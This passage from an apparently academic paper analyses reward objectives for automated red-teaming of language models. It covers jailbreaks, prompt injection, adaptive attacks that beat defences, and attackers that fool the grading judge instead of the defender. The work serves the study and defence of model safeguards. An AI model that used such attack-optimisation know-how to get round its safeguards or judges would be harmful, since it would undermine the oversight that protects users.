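If gibberish scores highly, a high score doesn't guarantee harm, so condition 2 already rules this case out. Changed requests are less clear-cut. Suppose an attacker is meant to get instructions for a weapon but makes the model leak private data instead. Rewarding the leak may teach the attacker to abandon difficult goals. But the leak is a real failure, and a real adversary could switch goals too. The developer can withhold the reward and still add the leak to her list of failures.

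Condition 7 applies the machine learning rule that a model's test data should be separate from its training data. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) makes this comparison for attacks. The final test should use an attack built after the defence is complete. If the developer then changes the defence, the attacker has to adapt to the new version.

Using the same judge to select and score responses can inflate results even without training. Chouldechova and colleagues compare two ways of scoring the best of several responses. In the first, one judge picks the best response and decides whether it succeeded. In the second, a separate scorer picks the response and the judge only decides whether it succeeded. On the same responses, the first method can never give a lower success rate, because whenever the judge accepts the scorer's pick, it could have picked that response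 itself.

The European Commission's text also supports Condition 8 by encouraging methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing a model's usefulness for medicine.

### Five objectives compared

The table applies the conditions to five objectives as used in published systems. A dash means the objective only directs an attacker, so a developer who trains on the resulting attacks must meet the condition another way.

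| Condition | Compliant opening | Classifier score | Negated defender reward | AdvGame's swapped goals | Rule-based reward for each goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Outcomes and threshold** | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| **2. Score certifies harm** | No | No | Depends on the scale | No | Partly |
| **3. Upper bound for the defender** | – | – | No | No | – |
| **4. No degenerate wins** | No | No | Depends on the scale | Yes | Yes |
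| **5. Solution without favourable ties** | – | – | Yes, if exactly opposed | In an ideal model | – |
| **6. Small errors, small losses** | – | – | Yes, if exactly opposed | In an ideal model | – |
| **7. Independent test judge** | Usually | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| **8. Cost for needless refusals** | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |

Using the negated defender reward as the attacker's reward may or may not give a well-posed objective, depending on how the defender's scale treats useless responses. With Self-RedTeam's scores, the attacker earns its maximum of 1.5 on a harmful request only if the judge finds a harmful answer. One of AdvGame's templates gives gibberish the same low mark as weapon instructions, so a maximum attacker reward on that scale is much weaker evidence of a harmful answer.

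**Swapped goals.** AdvGame fails condition 2 because its judge only compares. The attacker wins if its attack draws a more compliant response than another attack did, even if both responses are harmless. In the model of preferences that Paulus and colleagues use, the probability that response y beats response y′ is

σ( R(y) − R(y′) ),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Adding 100 to both rewards changes nothing, so no level of R can serve as a threshold. A developer could keep the comparisons for training and use a second judge with an absolute scale to decide which attacks to put on her list.

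For conditions 5 and 6, the ideal AdvGame defender does not depend on the attacker's payoffs, so errors in those payoffs do not harm it. A real defender does depend on which attacks it is exposed to, and the attacker can be sensitive to small biases. With AdvGame's setting of β = 0.1, a bias that moves the judge's preference between two attacks from 50% to 55% multiplies the favoured attack's probability relative to the other by (0.55/0.45)^10, or about seven.

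**Rule-based rewards.** These are the only objectives in the table that check whether the attacker achieved a particular result. Beutel and colleagues asked for criteria specific to what makes a request unsafe, such as a detailed explanation of how to embezzle money rather than how to commit some crime. But for prompt injections they deliberately generated random and irrelevant goals, such as persuading the user to exercise daily. An attack that achieves this goal proves that a stranger can control the model, which is worth knowing, but it does no harm in itself. The verdict for condition 4 also assumes that the goal's criterion is the only measure of success, which was true of their prompt injections but not their jailbreaks.

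Beutel and colleagues used two measures of success, and both fail condition 7. They graded jailbreaks with the same moderation classifier that supplied part of the reward, and graded injections with the same rule-based questions used in the reward. They warn that an attacker may succeed by fooling the grader instead of the defender, and have only anecdotal evidence that narrower questions reduce the problem.

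### Likely adversaries or the worst case

A developer can meet all eight conditions and still have to choose which attackers to prepare for. The red team could imitate the most likely attackers or look for the attacks that would harm the defender most.

Sinha and colleagues want red teams to focus on likely adversaries because red teaming is expensive. They recommend building attacker profiles from threat intelligence and system logs, updating them often, and setting priorities by the size of each risk and the likelihood that someone will exploit it. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming, none of which reported the preparatory stage in which cybersecurity teams normally agree on goals and a threat model. They still consider speculative threat models useful for discovering new techniques. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design*, guidance from a research centre at Georgetown University,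 also starts from a threat model that names the people involved and the consequences of an attack.

Some automated attackers already have realism built in. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) calls for readable test prompts that reflect what real users type. Beutel and colleagues penalise long attacks partly because they think real people are more likely to discover short ones.

Nasr and colleagues argue instead that a defence should be judged by how well it holds up against the strongest possible attacker, with no artificial limit on computing power. Cryptographers work this way, proving that a system resists every attacker whose computing power is below some very large limit. A defence that can be broken with a few days of computing on ordinary hardware doesn't meet that standard, even if no known criminal would make the effort.

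Their results also weaken the case for treating the two approaches as opposites. Against two defences that rearrange or mark the text in a prompt, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. People in a public competition found 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on the other. A test using only the benchmark's attacks would have missed weaknesses that ordinary contestants could find. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly predicts that a real attacker who knows about a defence will adapt to it.

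Nasr and colleagues say they didn't set out to measure how hard each defence is to break. A developer who learns only that her defence can fail doesn't know whether thousands of people could break it or only a few specialists.

#### What each choice costs

The example of leaks (8 units of harm) and insults (2 units) shows the trade-off. Suppose the developer's logs suggest that 90% of attackers only ever attempt insults and 10% only ever attempt leaks. If she covers leaks with probability c, the average harm per attack is

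0.9 × 2c + 0.1 × 8(1 − c) = 0.8 + c.

| Plan | Coverage of leaks | Average harm if the logs are right | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely adversaries** | 0 | 0.8 | 8 |
| **Worst harm of at most 4** | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4 |
| **Worst case** | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Planning for the worst case limits harm to at most 1.6 units, compared with as much as 8 if the developer plans for likely adversaries. But it doubles the average harm, because most of the protection goes to leaks that few people attempt.

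The realistic plan also depends heavily on the estimated share of attackers who want private data. If that share is above 20%, the plan with the lowest average harm puts all the protection into preventing leaks instead of none. Estimates based on logs can be wrong because the logs record attacks on the previous defender. Once there is no protection against leaks, some attackers who used to settle for insults may try to get private data instead.

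### A mixed population of attackers

A natural compromise is to train against a mixture, in which a share w of attackers look for the worst attack and the others behave as the logs suggest. For c up to 0.8, the average harm is then

(1 − w)(0.8 + c) + 8w(1 − c).

As w grows, the best plan changes abruptly at one in nine. Below that value, it is still to leave leaks unprotected, and above it, it is the worst-case plan. The change is abrupt because every unit of protection in the example is equally effective. With diminishing returns, the plan would probably change more smoothly, but a small error in w could still matter a great deal.

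The developer has more control if she limits the worst harm. She can minimise the average harm over likely adversaries while keeping the worst harm below the threshold from condition 1. With a threshold of 4, she covers leaks half the time, as in the middle row of the table. She does not need to estimate w, but she does need a way to measure the worst harm, and testing with a set of attackers can give only a lower bound on it.

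If she does use a mixture, the shares should be based on attempts instead of people. Suppose 99 users each try 10 jailbreaks by hand and one person runs a program that tries 1,000. That person is 1% of the attackers but makes about half of the attempts.

*Stop the Compartmentalization* (Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe, 2014) describes an approach for physical security that lies between assigning probabilities to types of attacker and preparing for any behaviour. It assumes that attackers are at least as likely to choose a more rewarding target as a less rewarding one. If the two families of attack are insults and leaks, and a developer knows only that attackers find insults more rewarding under a given defence, she would plan for at most half of attackers to attempt leaks. She has to rank the rewards correctly but doesn't need exact probabilities.

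The European Commission's text combines the two approaches differently. It says developers should at least match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study, use state-of-the-art methods to draw out what the model can do, and test safeguards under adversarial pressure. The abilities of realistic adversaries are therefore the minimum for the test, which is sensible when the developer's picture of those adversaries may be out of date. The developer should also report results separately for each type of attacker, since a low average can hide a rare but very damaging type.

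### When people disagree about harm

All of this assumes that H exists, but people disagree about what is harmful. Schwinn and colleagues point out that judgments of harm vary with culture and personal values, and that many responses, such as willing but incorrect ones, fall between a refusal and a clearly harmful answer. *Position* (2025) argues that research on attacks has become harder to define and evaluate since it turned to language models, partly because a general-purpose model has no single task to secure.

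This disagreement is partly about values and partly about measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues separate gaps in a definition from errors in applying it. Whether reproducing song lyrics counts as harm is a dispute about the definition, which a better judge cannot settle. A better judge can only fix errors, such as failing to recognise the lyrics.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend testing specific harms separately. Some benchmarks count copyright violations as safety failures, although some developers never trained their models to avoid such violations. Suppose a quarter of a benchmark's requests concern copyright and the rest concern weapons. A model that fails on 50% of the copyright requests and 2% of the weapons requests has an overall failure rate of 14%, the same as a model that fails on 14% of each. Separate scores show which model is more dangerous, without anyone having to decide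 how bad copyright violations are. The developer still has to decide that when she divides her protection between the two harms.

She can also test an objective without a complete definition of H:

1. Ask several reviewers which of two responses to the same request does more harm.
2. Keep the pairs on which nearly all of them agree.
3. Check that the objective ranks these pairs the same way.

An objective that fails this test is bad on any reasonable view of harm. Rewarding a compliant opening or the absence of a refusal phrase fails the test, because either can give a high score to an attack that produces a harmless response. The pairs should include responses from the attacker's own search, where a judge is most likely to be fooled. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because an attacker can still exploit cases where people disagree.

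For those cases, the developer can use both the lowest and highest ratings. If reviewers rate a response's harmfulness at 2, 5 and 9, she can reward the attacker by 2 and penalize the defender by 9. Even the most lenient reviewer will then consider anything the attacker reports harmful, and a defender with a low loss will satisfy even the strictest reviewer. However, the resulting model will avoid anything that even one reviewer objects to, so she has to choose her reviewers carefully.

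Disagreement may also matter less than it seems. Suppose everyone rates a leak at 8, but ratings of an insult range from 1 to 4. If h is the harm of an insult, the split with the lowest worst harm satisfies 8(1 − c) = hc, so

c = 8/(8 + h).

The best coverage of leaks is then between 0.67 and 0.89, depending on whom she believes. The surrogate's coverage of 0.4 would be best only if an insult did 12 units of harm, 1.5 times as much as a leak.
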